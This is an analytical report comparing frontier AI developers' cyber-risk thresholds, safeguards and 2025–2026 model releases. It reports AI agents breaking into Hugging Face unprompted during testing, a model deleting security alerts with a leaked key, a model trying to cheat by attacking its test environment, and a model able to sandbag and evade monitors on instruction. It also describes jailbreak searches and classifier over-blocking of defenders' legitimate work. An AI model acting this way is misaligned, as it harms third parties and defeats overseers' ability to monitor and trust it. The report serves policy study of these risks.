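Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), the company first decides which capabilities to track. It must be able to measure the capability and describe a plausible way for it to lead to severe harm, which means thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. The harm must also be immediate or impossible to remedy, and attackers must not have been able to cause it at the same scale or cost with the tools of 2021. OpenAI tracks cybersecurity, biological and chemical weapons, and AI that speeds up AI research.

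The developer then sets a threshold for each capability. The Frontier Model Forum advises companies to start with detailed scenarios that specify the attacker, techniques, stages of the attack and likely damage, and to identify the bottlenecks where AI would help most.

Developers can't test whether a model has crossed a threshold by letting it attack real companies, so they use substitutes such as cyber ranges and decide in advance which scores would be worrying. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, a companion document from May 2026, explains that some tests can show that a model hasn't reached a threshold, but a high score does not prove that it has. Experts therefore also consider other evidence. An internal Safety Advisory Group then makes a recommendation, which OpenAI's leadership accepts or rejects.

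Models improve between tests, so developers also want a warning before a model reaches the threshold. In its first framework, Google DeepMind (2024) aimed to repeat its tests after every three months of fine-tuning progress and to leave a safety margin. If cyber time horizons double every 4.7 months, as AISI estimated in February 2026, they grow by about 56% in three months, so the margin has to be fairly large. With a threshold of ten hours, the warning would have to come at about 6.4 hours.

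OpenAI requires safeguards at two thresholds, High and Critical. Before it releases a model that has reached High in cybersecurity, it must have safeguards against misuse and protect the model from theft. Before using such a model widely inside the company, it must also guard against harmful actions the model might take without being told to. At Critical, OpenAI requires safeguards even during development, and it promises to halt development until it has worked out what they should be.

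Other developers' frameworks have a similar structure. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists further features they share, including conditions for halting development, a commitment not to underestimate models in tests, and some form of oversight.

### OpenAI's High and Critical thresholds

OpenAI published its first framework in December 2023 as a beta version and called it a "living document". According to *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats*, a survey from the University of California, Berkeley (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026), the framework included an efficiency test of whether a model more than doubled people's productivity on key tasks in a cyber operation. A model that cut the time an attacker needed to adapt an exploit from ten hours to four would have met this test, even if it did nothing by itself.

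OpenAI dropped that test, and Jackson and colleagues could not find out why. OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) described the new version, published in April 2025, as more sharply focused on the risks that matter most.

Under the new version, a model reaches High if it removes "existing bottlenecks to scaling cyber operations". OpenAI says a model could do this by automating whole attacks on "reasonably hardened targets", or by automating both the finding and exploiting of vulnerabilities that are useful in real operations. High therefore mainly concerns an increase in familiar kinds of attack.

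The Critical level covers new kinds of threat. A model reaches it if, with tools but without human help, it can find and exploit zero-days of every severity in many well-protected critical systems, or if it can invent and carry out a novel attack on a hardened target when given a general goal.

The May 2026 document adds a second set of levels, which OpenAI wrote to comply with new laws in California and the European Union. Tier 1 covers help that is no better than what public resources provide, or material help with known methods. Tier 2 is nearly the same as High, but specifies "substantial capability uplift to small organizations". Tier 3 repeats Critical almost word for word.

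But the two documents define harm very differently. The newer one covers risks of more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in losses from a single incident, so its financial figure is at least a hundred times lower than the "hundreds of billions" in the Preparedness Framework. OpenAI kept almost the same capability descriptions, even though a weaker model could presumably cause the smaller harm. This suggests that it did not calculate the thresholds from either figure.

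OpenAI (2026) said that the Preparedness Framework "remains the foundation" of its approach to the most serious risks. Three months later, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) announced that the company needed a broader approach and would revise the framework. At the end of September, OpenAI was still working out how to codify its new practices, according to its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*. The planned changes mostly concern safeguards during training. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) used the April 2025 wording of the Critical threshold to assess a model in September.

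### Google DeepMind's move to "sufficient uplift"

Google DeepMind has twice rewritten its cyber thresholds, which it calls Critical Capability Levels. The first two versions had one level for automating attacks and another for helping human attackers.

| Version | Automation | Help for people |
|---|---|---|
| May 2024 | Fully automates opportunistic attacks on poorly protected organisations | Enables an amateur to carry out severe attacks, such as disrupting national infrastructure |
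| February 2025 | Drastically cuts the cost of complete attacks on poorly protected organisations | Cuts the overall cost of high-impact attacks by a factor of ten or more |
| September 2025 onwards | No separate level | Gives "sufficient uplift" with high-impact attacks to cause additional severe harm |

Google DeepMind also changed the type of attacker its framework described. In 2024 the company was worried about amateurs. By February 2025, its concern was "fairly well-resourced threat actors" who could attack governments and infrastructure more cheaply and therefore more often (Google DeepMind, 2025). The current text does not specify a type of attacker.

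The latest version of Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) clarifies that uplift means an increase over what attackers could do without generative AI. It also adds lower "tracked" levels, meant to catch significant risks before they become severe. Google has set these for some other dangers, including chemical and biological weapons, but not for cyberattacks.

Google DeepMind (2025) wrote that its September 2025 revision "sharpened" its definitions to identify the threats that need the most rigorous treatment. The new definition may well be narrower, but it is harder for outsiders to apply. With reliable cost data, they could check whether a model made attacks ten times cheaper, as the old definition required, but they can't tell whether making attacks three times cheaper would be "sufficient" under the new one.

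The revision also removed Google DeepMind's 2024 level for fully automating opportunistic attacks on poorly protected organisations. That level would have been useful in 2026, because exploit_agent's automated attacks on unpatched websites are very close to what it described. Under the current framework, the model behind such a system would require action only if the resulting harm was severe.

### Anthropic and the other developers

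Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy works similarly for biological weapons, where reaching a threshold triggers stronger safeguards. For a long time it treated cyberattacks differently. Version 2.2, from 2025, listed cyber operations as a capability to investigate but didn't tie it to a required set of safeguards, so Jackson and colleagues enter its risk level as "N/A". Anthropic described this capability as the ability to "significantly enhance or automate sophisticated destructive cyber attacks", for example by discovering chains of zero-days or running large intrusions that are hard to detect.

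A developer without a formal threshold can still take precautions, but it has not said in advance when it must. Anthropic later set out tiers of cyber risk in a separate compliance document. Jackson and colleagues note that these tiers depend on how novel and persistent an attack is and how much of it the model automates.

Their survey, from January 2026, also covers the following developers:

- **Microsoft** has a High level for models that give people of low to medium skill "meaningful uplift" in highly disruptive attacks, including attacks on critical infrastructure. Its Critical level covers similar help for low-skilled people in exploiting major vulnerabilities, and models that enable well-resourced experts to use new strategies against hardened targets.
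- **Amazon** describes a person with an undergraduate's understanding of hacking. Its threshold is "material uplift" that lets this person discover valuable new vulnerabilities and automate their exploitation.
- **Meta** starts from outcomes. Two of them are the automated takeover of a fully patched corporate network and the automated discovery of zero-days that would take expert teams at least a month to find. The third is large-scale fraud, such as running long romance scams from beginning to end for much less than criminals charge.
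- **xAI** had no cyber threshold. It relied on training its models to refuse harmful requests, and planned to add thresholds later.

Cohere, Naver and Nvidia acknowledged the risk but had not set a threshold. Several other companies had published no framework, including Zhipu AI and DeepSeek, both of which make open models that AISI later tested as possible tools for attackers.

The table compares the main thresholds. It includes Magic, a start-up whose policy is the most precise.

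| Threshold | Whose ability | Compared with what | Targets | Autonomy | Scale of harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI High | Not stated; small organisations in the 2026 document | Tools of 2021 | Reasonably hardened | Attacks or exploitation automated | Thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars |
| OpenAI Critical | Not stated | Tools of 2021 | Hardened, including critical systems | No human help | As for High |
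| Google (2026) | Not stated | No generative AI | Not stated | Not required | "Severe" |
| Anthropic (2025) | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated | Not required | "Destructive" |
| Meta, networks and zero-days | Not stated | Black-market prices; a month's work by experts | Fully patched networks; popular, well-secured software | Complete | Ransom or theft of vital company data |
| Microsoft High | Low to medium skill | Not stated | Any, including infrastructure | Not required | "Highly disruptive or destructive" |
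| Microsoft Critical | Low skill, or well-resourced experts | Not stated | Major vulnerabilities; hardened targets for experts | Not required | Not stated |
| Amazon | Moderate skill | Other public research and tools | High-value vulnerabilities | Exploitation automated | Not stated |
| Magic | Experts, or a computer science student | Cost without the model | Infrastructure, zero-days, government secrets | Not required | Not stated |
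| xAI | No cyber threshold | – | – | – | Over 100 deaths or $1 billion |

OpenAI's 2021 baseline comes from its general rule for choosing which dangers to track, not from its cyber thresholds, which do not mention a date. xAI's figures define a "catastrophic" event and do not set a level of cyber capability that triggers action.

### One model, several verdicts

Suppose a company trains a model that is an excellent adviser but a poor agent. A computer science student can use it to find an unknown flaw in the software that runs a water company's pumps. The model then writes and tests an exploit by itself. But it can't reliably navigate networks, so the student has to direct every later step. No public tool would help the student as much.

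This model would cross Microsoft's High threshold, because the student has limited skill and a water company is critical infrastructure. It would very probably cross Amazon's, since the student has found a valuable new flaw and the model has automated the exploit. It would not cross Meta's, because finding the flaw and carrying out the attack both require a person. It would also not reach OpenAI's Critical threshold.

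It is less clear whether the model meets OpenAI's High threshold. It automates neither the whole attack nor the discovery of the flaw, so it fits neither of OpenAI's two descriptions. But OpenAI introduces them with the word "including", so they may be only examples. In that case the model might still qualify, because it has certainly made it easier to find flaws, which is a traditional bottleneck. Google's decision would depend on how much additional harm it expected, which can't be determined from the description of the model.

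If a rival has already released an equally capable model, the new model no longer crosses Amazon's threshold, which counts only help beyond what other public tools provide. Google's threshold is unaffected because it compares the model with a world without generative AI, but Google also considers what other public models can do when it decides whether a release is acceptable. OpenAI allows itself to relax safeguards in a similar situation, although it promises to stay more protective than the rival.

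Jackson and colleagues warn that comparing each model with the previous ones can gradually make dangerous abilities seem normal. For example, if each of five successive models makes attackers 30% more productive than the one before, no single release looks alarming, but attackers end up 3.7 times as productive as they were before the first.

### Vague words, full automation and self-assessment

Jackson and colleagues also criticise words such as "meaningful", "material", "significant" and "reasonably", which developers rarely define. Two honest evaluators could disagree about whether the same test results showed "material" uplift, and a developer under pressure to release a model could pick the more convenient reading.

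OpenAI's main requirement for safeguards at the High capability level is that they "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm. A critical essay, *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, argues that this standard would be right for any dangerous capability, so it does little to specify what OpenAI has to do.

The essay also objects that OpenAI's High threshold requires automation, when AI might make human attackers far more effective before it can replace them. Two cases from 2025 partly support this objection, since the extortionist and GTG-1002 carried out serious attacks with people still in charge. OpenAI could reply that neither case came close to causing the thousands of deaths that its framework is meant to prevent. The objection also applies to Meta, but not to Microsoft or Google, whose thresholds cover AI that helps human attackers.

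Jackson and colleagues think that developers focus too much on novel and spectacular attacks. In January 2026 they gave Meta's scenario of a takeover of a fully patched network as an example of an unlikely event that could distract from gradual changes in common attacks. That example now looks weaker, because by November OpenAI's models were taking over AISI's hardened range, though under easier conditions than a real attack. The essay had similarly called OpenAI's Critical threshold "extremely high" in 2025, and OpenAI decided that its Astra model had reached it less than a year and a half later. The wider point about common attacks still holds, because stolen passwords and unpatched equipment still account for so many break-ins.

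Frameworks are also often unclear about what a developer is testing. A model may fail against a hardened target when a novice uses it but succeed when an expert does. If a company tests only with novices, or with a poor scaffold, it may wrongly place the model below a threshold that a skilled attacker would easily reach with it.

The company that wants to release a model also decides whether the model has crossed the threshold. OpenAI's first framework promised that independent experts would audit its test results. The essay says that OpenAI ignored this commitment, and the 2025 version calls for outside evaluation only when the company thinks a release warrants it. A review of Google's latest version, *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, finds that it too relies on internal judgement and has limited accountability to outsiders.

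Even a developer's internal arrangements can be hard to follow from outside. The Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded its preparedness team in July 2026, but OpenAI says the team still exists (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI preparedness team*).

OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, from November 2026, announces that four outside organizations, Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire, will evaluate its safeguards, its monitoring and the alignment of its models. This is an improvement, but OpenAI still decides whether a model has crossed a threshold. Self-assessment can also go against a developer's interests. OpenAI placed Astra at its highest level, which delayed the model's release.

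### Would numbers be better?

Developers have a reasonable case for leaving numbers out. Google says that the science of assessing AI risk is still developing and that its assessments will often involve "some level of subjective analysis". A precise figure could hide that uncertainty without reducing it. Nobody has shown, for example, that the risk stops being tolerable when attackers' costs fall tenfold.

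Test scores would make especially poor thresholds. They depend on the testers' effort, so a developer could stay below a limit by testing less thoroughly. Some models may also deliberately perform worse when they recognise a test, a behaviour OpenAI studies as "sandbagging". Tests can also become too easy, as ExploitBench did, so a threshold based on one could soon stop distinguishing between strong models.

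These are good arguments against a single number that triggers safeguards automatically. They are weaker as a defence of "sufficient uplift", which a developer can even more easily interpret to suit itself. Even a somewhat arbitrary number lets both the developer and outsiders tell when a model has crossed it.

Magic's 2024 policy sets a more precise threshold. One of its tests is whether a model makes it at least ten times cheaper for a malicious expert to discover zero-days or break critical infrastructure. Another is whether a talented computer science undergraduate with three months and $1 million of computing power would have a "substantial chance" of breaking critical infrastructure. The second test still requires a judgment about what counts as "substantial".

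Whether a model achieves a tenfold cut also depends on which costs are counted. Suppose that, in the earlier example of a $30,000 break-in, the gang spends $20,000 on finding and exploiting a zero-day. A model that cuts this part to $2,000 has made it ten times cheaper and may well have crossed Magic's threshold. But the whole attack still costs $12,000, a 2.5-fold cut, so the model would not have crossed the threshold that Google DeepMind used in early 2025, which counted overall costs. Even if the zero-day were free, the attack would still cost $10,000, a third of the original amount.

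The answer changes again if we measure the cost per successful attack. Originally, one attempt in five succeeded, so each success cost $150,000. If the model also raises the success rate to four in five, each success costs $15,000, exactly a tenfold cut. A developer would therefore have to say which cost it meant and where its data on attackers' spending came from.

### Thresholds from Bayesian networks

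Jackson and colleagues propose replacing the yes-or-no threshold with a probability estimate from a Bayesian network. This is a diagram in which each node represents something uncertain, such as the quality of a model's phishing emails, and arrows show which nodes influence which others. Each node has a table of probabilities, and when new evidence changes the probabilities at one node, a program updates the rest.

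Their worked example is phishing. They break the risk down into the ways AI can change it, including more realistic messages, better targeting, automated infrastructure and greater volume, and set these against defences that also use AI. They aim to make each part measurable and then combine the parts into one estimate. They do not claim to have found the correct threshold.

A much smaller network, with invented numbers, shows how the method works. Suppose experts think there is a 30% chance that a new model writes phishing emails as well as a professional. Suppose also that professional emails trick 5% of recipients and ordinary ones trick 1%. The expected success rate is then 0.3 × 5% + 0.7 × 1% = 2.2%, or 220 victims for every 10,000 emails.

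The developer now runs a test, and the model passes. A model of professional quality would pass 90% of the time and a weaker one 20% of the time. Bayes' rule gives the new probability that the model is of professional quality:

(0.3 × 0.9) / (0.3 × 0.9 + 0.7 × 0.2) = 0.27 / 0.41, or about 66%

The expected number of victims rises to about 363. If the developer had set its threshold at 300 victims, it would have to act, even though nobody is certain how capable the model is. If better email filters stopped half the messages, the estimate would fall to about 181 and the model would be below the threshold. A framework based only on the model's ability would not account for such changes.

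Experts' guesses can also be revised as data comes in. Jackson and colleagues suggest treating each estimate as if it came from a certain number of observations, with a larger number for a more confident expert. Suppose the 5% guess counts as 100 emails, five of which worked. If investigators then find that 12 of 400 real emails of this quality worked, the combined estimate is 17 out of 500, or 3.4%.

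The method can estimate a risk, but someone still has to decide how many victims are too many. Its results also depend on how the builders draw the arrows, and a developer could choose favourable numbers for the tables, just as it could choose a favourable reading of "material".

Phishing is also a relatively easy case, because attackers send huge numbers of emails and companies regularly test their own staff with fake ones. An attack that cut off a country's electricity would have few precedents, so most of the probabilities would be guesses. Publishing the network would at least let outsiders see and dispute those guesses.

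## What did developers do when their models reached those levels?

OpenAI and Anthropic kept releasing models but withheld the strongest cyber functions from most users. In September 2026, OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, the first model it had rated Critical, two days after confirming the rating. Anthropic first gave Claude Mythos Preview only to selected defenders. Two months later, it made a successor generally available, with safeguards that send some requests to a weaker model.

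### OpenAI's first High model

On 10 December 2025, OpenAI said in *Strengthening cyber resilience as AI capabilities advance* that it was preparing for each new model as though it could reach High. Its models' scores on capture-the-flag tasks had risen from 27% in August to 76% in November. In Axios' *New OpenAI models likely pose "high" cybersecurity risk, company says*, OpenAI researcher Fouad Matin said the main reason for concern was that models could now work for long periods, but that any defended network would catch this kind of brute-force attack "pretty easily".

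Eight days later, OpenAI released a programming model, GPT-5.2-Codex, and judged it below High. *Addendum to GPT-5.2 System Card* (2025), the safety report OpenAI published with the model, explains why. OpenAI had studied past attacks that caused severe harm and concluded that each one required three skills: finding advanced exploits, automating a whole attack, and working consistently enough to attack at scale or stay hidden. It tested the first with capture-the-flag tasks, the second with simulated networks, and the third with CVE-Bench, a set of real flaws in web applications.

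GPT-5.2-Codex did not meet the standard for consistency. OpenAI argued that even occasional mistakes rule out large-scale operations. That is plausible for a spy inside one guarded network, but not for automated systems like exploit_agent, which can succeed overall even if they fail on most of their targets.

Google DeepMind had already found in 2025 that Gemini 2.5 Pro had reached the alert threshold for cyber uplift, which is meant as an early warning, but not the Critical Capability Level itself.

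OpenAI's next programming model, GPT-5.3-Codex, passed all three tests. OpenAI wrote in its *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (5 February 2026) that it had no "definitive evidence" that the model was High but could not rule it out, so it would apply the safeguards. Most of the improvement was on the simulated networks, where the new model completed 12 of 15 scenarios, up from its predecessor's 8. On CVE-Bench the score rose only from 87% to 90%. OpenAI ran 34 of these challenges three times each, so about three more successes in 102 attempts were enough for the new model to pass on consistency, where its predecessor had failed.

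Irregular, which tested both models for OpenAI, found little difference between them. GPT-5.3-Codex did better at simulated network attacks and slightly worse at finding and exploiting flaws, and neither model solved any of Irregular's long attack scenarios. OpenAI could have used these results to justify leaving GPT-5.3-Codex below High, so it seems to have been cautious.

### Project Glasswing and Claude Fable 5

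Anthropic announced Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026 and limited access to defenders. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* names eleven outside launch partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation, and mentions more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software. They were to use the model to find and fix flaws in their own products before attackers had a similar model. The software developer Willison (2026) wrote that Anthropic thought the industry needed time to prepare.

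By early June the partners had found more than 10,000 flaws of high or critical severity, according to Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026). Anthropic then added about 150 organisations, many in industries mostly missing from the first group, such as power, water and healthcare. That brought the total to roughly 200, but Anthropic expected hundreds of thousands of organisations and researchers to need such tools. A firm like the freight company would benefit only indirectly, by installing fixes from the makers of its software.

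In the same announcement, dated 2 June, Anthropic said that a general release would need safeguards that neither it nor, to its knowledge, any other developer had yet built. One week later it released Claude Fable 5 to everyone and called the model's safeguards robust enough. Anthropic had presumably almost finished them by 2 June, since outsiders spent more than 1,000 hours testing them before the launch, but the two statements are hard to reconcile.

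Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026) explains that the two products are the same underlying model. Mythos 5 has no cyber restrictions, and Anthropic gave it only to Glasswing participants. Fable 5 comes with classifiers, separate AI systems that look for requests about cybersecurity, biology or chemistry, and for attempts to copy the model's abilities. When a classifier detects either, an older and weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8, answers instead, and the user is told.

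Anthropic had good reason to hold some abilities back. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) reports that in one test Mythos wrote an exploit for a known flaw in the core of Windows in 31 minutes. With the classifiers on, Fable 5 made no progress on Anthropic's attack tasks. But The Hacker News' *Anthropic Releases Claude Fable 5* (2026) notes that this test blocked flagged requests instead of passing them to Opus, and that nobody was trying to evade the classifiers. In normal use an attacker would still have Opus 4.8, and Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) puts Fable 5's performance on cyber tasks at about that model's level. Several of the intrusions in Anthropic's September threat report involved Opus models.

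Other testers did try to get past the classifiers, mainly by looking for a universal jailbreak, a method that lets a user use a model as if it had no safeguards. The 1,000 hours of outside testing produced none, although AISI made progress towards one in a short trial.

Anthropic says the classifiers intervene in fewer than 5% of sessions. That figure includes justified interventions and those about biology, so the share of needlessly interrupted sessions must be lower. It is also an average over all users, most of whom never ask about security, and a security engineer might trigger the classifiers every day. *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, an essay on the system card, defends the arrangement by arguing that the practical alternative to Fable was Opus for every request, not unrestricted Mythos. This is a good answer for most customers, but it is less helpful to a defender who needs the abilities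 that Fable withholds.

The classifiers also made the model harder to evaluate. *Claude Fable 5's Benchmark Problems* reports that several independent organisations could not fully test Fable 5 because it refused some of their questions or passed them to Opus. Some testers withheld their private questions because Anthropic now stores all prompts for 30 days. After a US government order took both models offline in June, Fable 5 returned with an additional classifier. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* acknowledges that the new classifier flags harmless requests more often during routine programming.

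### The intrusion at Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models, while OpenAI was testing their hacking ability. No user had asked for the attack. METR investigated in August and found that about 700 agents had taken part, apparently more to learn how the test was scored than to steal the answers.

Until then, OpenAI's safeguards had dealt mainly with human attackers. Its framework required protection against harmful actions by a High model inside the company, but in February OpenAI wrote that its cyber work had "focused primarily on misuse risks". There had already been a small warning in one of the February tests, when GPT-5.3-Codex set off alarms on a simulated network, found a key that the testers had exposed by mistake, and used it to delete the alerts.

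Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* reports that OpenAI had switched off its safeguards against misuse for the test, so they could not have stopped the July intrusion. OpenAI later reran the case and concluded that its normal safeguards would have prevented the intrusion. That is reassuring about customers' use of the models, but developers have to switch safeguards off to measure what a model can do, so testing needs its own protections.

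OpenAI now plans for severe harm from either a malicious user or a model acting without authorisation. It applies safeguards against unauthorised model actions during training as well as after release. Before the incident, it had not monitored every training run in which a model used tools. Under rules it announced on 18 August, automated monitors examine every such run of its stronger models. Staff are expected to pause the work if they receive a top-priority alert and cannot show within 30 minutes that it is false. The monitoring adds roughly 20% to the cost of the computing it covers.

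Anthropic disclosed similar breaches by its own models after OpenAI did, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face*.

### Astra reaches Critical

OpenAI was still developing Astra, which was not the model in the Hugging Face case. On 7 August, *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) announced that the company could no longer rule out a Critical rating for Astra. OpenAI paused any internal use of the model that did not meet new security requirements. It had also paused some training of its latest models for two weeks after the July incident, and it held back its largest planned training run until 28 August. It confirmed Astra's Critical rating on 1 September and released the model on 3 September.

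OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes the tests. OpenAI had dropped the capture-the-flag tasks and CVE-Bench, which had become too easy. It thinks Astra's perfect score on ExploitBench may be inflated because the model may have learned about some of the flaws in training. In one task, Astra failed to exploit the flaw it was given, then exploited a different one it recalled. OpenAI therefore built a second test from 20 flaws made public more recently. Astra did far better on it than GPT-5.6 Sol, and found and used two zero-days during the test.

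The most important evidence came from long laboratory trials against real software. OpenAI's experts supervised Astra for safety but gave it no ideas or directions. Astra broke out of a widely used browser after 29 hours, although the experts then found that this copy lacked some of the usual protections. Given the official version, Astra adapted its attack in another 12 hours. Starting from an ordinary user's account, it also took full control of a well-protected operating system within 12 hours.

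Irregular's results were also impressive, but less clearly at the Critical level. Its FrontierCyber test uses current commercial software and hardware with no planted flaws, and sorts the challenges by expected difficulty.

| FrontierCyber challenges | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Easy | 14% | 63% |
| Medium | 15% | 30% |
| Hard | 17% | 39% |
| Elite (7 challenges) | None | None |
| All 226 | 34 solved | 86 solved |

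Astra found zero-days in a popular database system and in a modern phone. It also found one in a browser, but Irregular had turned off the browser's sandbox, the barrier that keeps a hostile web page away from the rest of the computer. Irregular saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target.

One way for a model to reach Critical is to produce zero-day exploits for "many" hardened systems, but OpenAI describes only two such successes in detail. Irregular tested many more systems and found that Astra failed against the best-defended ones. The two companies may mean different things by "hardened", and OpenAI gave Astra the source code, many hours and up to 64 helper agents. The Critical rating seems reasonable as a precaution, though OpenAI presents it as a finding.

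By then, Irregular had tested four of OpenAI's models on short exercises of the same three kinds. The table shows each model's average success rates and the number of long scenarios it solved at least once.

| Model | OpenAI's rating | Network attacks | Finding and exploiting flaws | Avoiding detection | Long scenarios |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex | Below High | 68% | 75% | 52% | None |
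| GPT-5.3-Codex | Treated as High | 86% | 72% | 53% | None |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | High | 94% | 85% | 51% | 6 of 10 |
| GPT-6 Astra | Critical | 100% | 100% | 52% | 9 of 10 |

Small differences mean little here, because GPT-5.2-Codex had scored 79% on network attacks when Irregular first tested it in December. But the models became much better at everything except avoiding detection, where they made no progress in nine months. This supports Matin's remark that a defended network would catch them, and suggests that AISI's Zero Energy range was considerably easier because it had no defenders.

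### How the safeguards work, and whom they hinder

If the gang asks a model for an exploit for the freight company's remote-access server, the first safeguard is **refusal training**, in which the developer trains the model to decline harmful requests. OpenAI tested this with prompts written to trick its models into helping with cyberattacks. Astra refused 91.5% of them and GPT-5.6 Sol refused 59%. But the gang can try again after a refusal. If each attempt on Astra had an independent 8.5% chance of success, ten attempts would give the gang about a 59% chance of succeeding at least once.

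The second safeguard, **monitoring**, would then have to catch the gang. In OpenAI's system, a fast classifier picks out conversations about cybersecurity, and a slower model judges whether they are dangerous. In OpenAI's February tests on deliberately difficult examples, the slower model caught 89% of the dangerous responses, but only 24% of the responses it flagged were dangerous.

False alarms can be an even bigger problem in everyday use because real attackers are rare. Suppose that one in 1,000 conversations about security is dangerous, and that a monitor catches 89% of the dangerous ones and wrongly flags 2% of the rest. In 100,000 conversations, it would catch 89 of the 100 dangerous ones but also flag 1,998 harmless ones, so more than 95% of its alarms would be false.

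A developer therefore wants a response that does little harm in a false alarm. One option is to reroute the request to a weaker model, so that an innocent programmer still gets an answer. Anthropic did this with Fable 5, and OpenAI did it with some risky requests to GPT-5.3-Codex. OpenAI can also make Astra more cautious for a particular account.

Account bans are the most severe response, and OpenAI has people review some of the riskiest cases. Bans make repeated attempts risky, because each failure may bring an attacker closer to losing their account. But a banned attacker can come back under a new name or use a stolen account, as several groups in the threat reports did. OpenAI also acknowledges that attackers could split up their requests, as GTG-1002 did.

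The last safeguard, **trusted access**, is meant to reduce the harm to defenders. OpenAI started Trusted Access for Cyber in February 2026. Organisations apply for their teams, individuals prove their identity, and OpenAI continues to monitor them all. Astra's version, Daybreak Blue, began with a limited set of organisations, and individual members must turn on extra account security. This is sensible because a trusted account would be more useful to a thief than an ordinary one.

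Astra's standard safeguards block nearly all work on test exploits and simulated attacks, for a hospital's security team as well as for a criminal. Defenders often build a test exploit to find out whether a flaw needs an urgent fix. OpenAI reported that the standard version of Astra completed 2.4% of such tasks and Daybreak Blue completed 92%. For simulated attacks of the kind that red teams carry out, the figures were 7.4% and 76.9%. OpenAI warned before the release that the safeguards would create more friction than it ultimately wanted.

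The evidence that the safeguards stop attackers has improved since February, when hired testers spent 1,375 hours attacking OpenAI's monitor and found six universal jailbreaks. AISI developed one in about ten hours, so skill mattered more than time. OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex anyway, reasoning that its other safeguards would help and that it could fix the gaps. Before Astra's release, four private companies looked for jailbreaks and found none serious enough to meet OpenAI's criteria. OpenAI's own automated search found some jailbreaks that got the model to help with exploits, and the company added protections against them.

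The evidence about unauthorised actions is weaker. OpenAI gave its models very hard hacking tasks along with a chance to cheat by attacking the surrounding systems. GPT-5.6 Sol tried to cheat in 56% of the tests, and Astra never did. But OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) also reports that Astra has more control over its written reasoning, which the monitors read, and that when instructed to evade its monitors, it could deliberately do badly on tests without being caught. This does not show that Astra evades monitors on its own, but it makes the absence of cheating attempts somewhat less reassuring.

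### Did the thresholds hold?

In December 2025, Axios described OpenAI's Critical level as the point at which models are unsafe to release publicly. OpenAI released a Critical model nine months later, which can make it look as if the company abandoned its threshold as soon as it became inconvenient.

The framework doesn't support that conclusion, because it never banned releasing Critical models that had suitable safeguards. If the safeguards work, the public doesn't get a Critical tool, because the version of Astra available to them refuses almost all requests to build exploits. Anthropic used the same reasoning when it released Fable 5. The rating also led OpenAI to delay the model, pause research and spend more on computing.

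It is less clear whether OpenAI kept its promise to halt development. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) notes that the framework had committed the company to a pause while it worked out safeguards. OpenAI stopped some of its work but let any Astra training that met the new security requirements continue. That is defensible if those requirements were the safeguards the framework called for. It is still a generous reading of "halt", and only OpenAI judged whether that reading was justified.

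Both companies have also loosened their commitments. In February, OpenAI wrote that its framework was ambiguous about using High models internally, and that it had meant to require safeguards only for models that could also work alone for long periods. It admitted it had no robust test of that ability. That month, Anthropic softened an earlier promise to pause development if its models became too capable, according to Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026).

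The thresholds have therefore led developers to add safeguards, but they haven't kept any of these models off the market for long. Astra reached the public 27 days after OpenAI first suspected it was Critical. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) notes that both companies were delaying or restricting some models but neither was stopping. Whether this is enough depends on how well the safeguards work, and OpenAI's full report on them is confidential. The decision to release a model would be much easier to trust if an outside body could read that report and had the power to delay the release.

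### How much time does restriction buy?

Restricting a model gives defenders a head start until attackers can get an equally capable one elsewhere. Anthropic estimated in June 2026 that many other companies would have models like Mythos within six to twelve months, and might release them without safeguards. OpenAI's *Cybersecurity Action Plan* also predicts that advanced cyber abilities will soon spread beyond a few American laboratories.

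If open models continue to trail the best closed ones by four to seven months, as AISI's tests suggest, an open model as capable as Astra would appear between January and April 2027. Anyone could run it without monitoring and could try to train away its refusals. A competing closed model can shorten the head start further. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 matched Mythos Preview on AISI's expert tasks within weeks, and OpenAI put it on general release, though with safeguards.

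A few months can be valuable if defenders use them well. Suppose a software maker uses Mythos to find 200 serious flaws and can fix 30 a month. After four months, an attacker with an equally good model could still find the remaining 80, but by the end of the seventh month the company would have fixed them all. Anthropic says checking, reporting and fixing flaws has become the bottleneck, so extra staff for this work could help as much as a longer restriction.

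Fixes also protect only those who install them, and systems like exploit_agent can use each new fix to find the flaw it repairs. A head start for large software makers could therefore leave slower customers in more danger for a while, unless they learn to install fixes within days. The freight company, which took three weeks, would be one of those slower customers.

Restricting access to the strongest models does little about the many attacks that don't need them. The case for restriction is strongest for zero-days in widely used software. Mythos and Astra are far ahead of what most criminals can do there, and a fix from one company can protect millions of people. A head start of four to seven months is worth having for fixing these flaws, but the case for keeping defenders out weakens as open models catch up.

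## Which cyber thresholds have governments written into rules or applied to releases?

The United States, the European Union and California have all defined dangerous cyber capability in words, but none has published a measurable threshold at which a developer must act. The EU and California leave developers to set the threshold, and the US government keeps its threshold secret. In June 2026, US officials made Anthropic withdraw two models and asked OpenAI to hold back another, and never fully explained why.

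### The US order of October 2023

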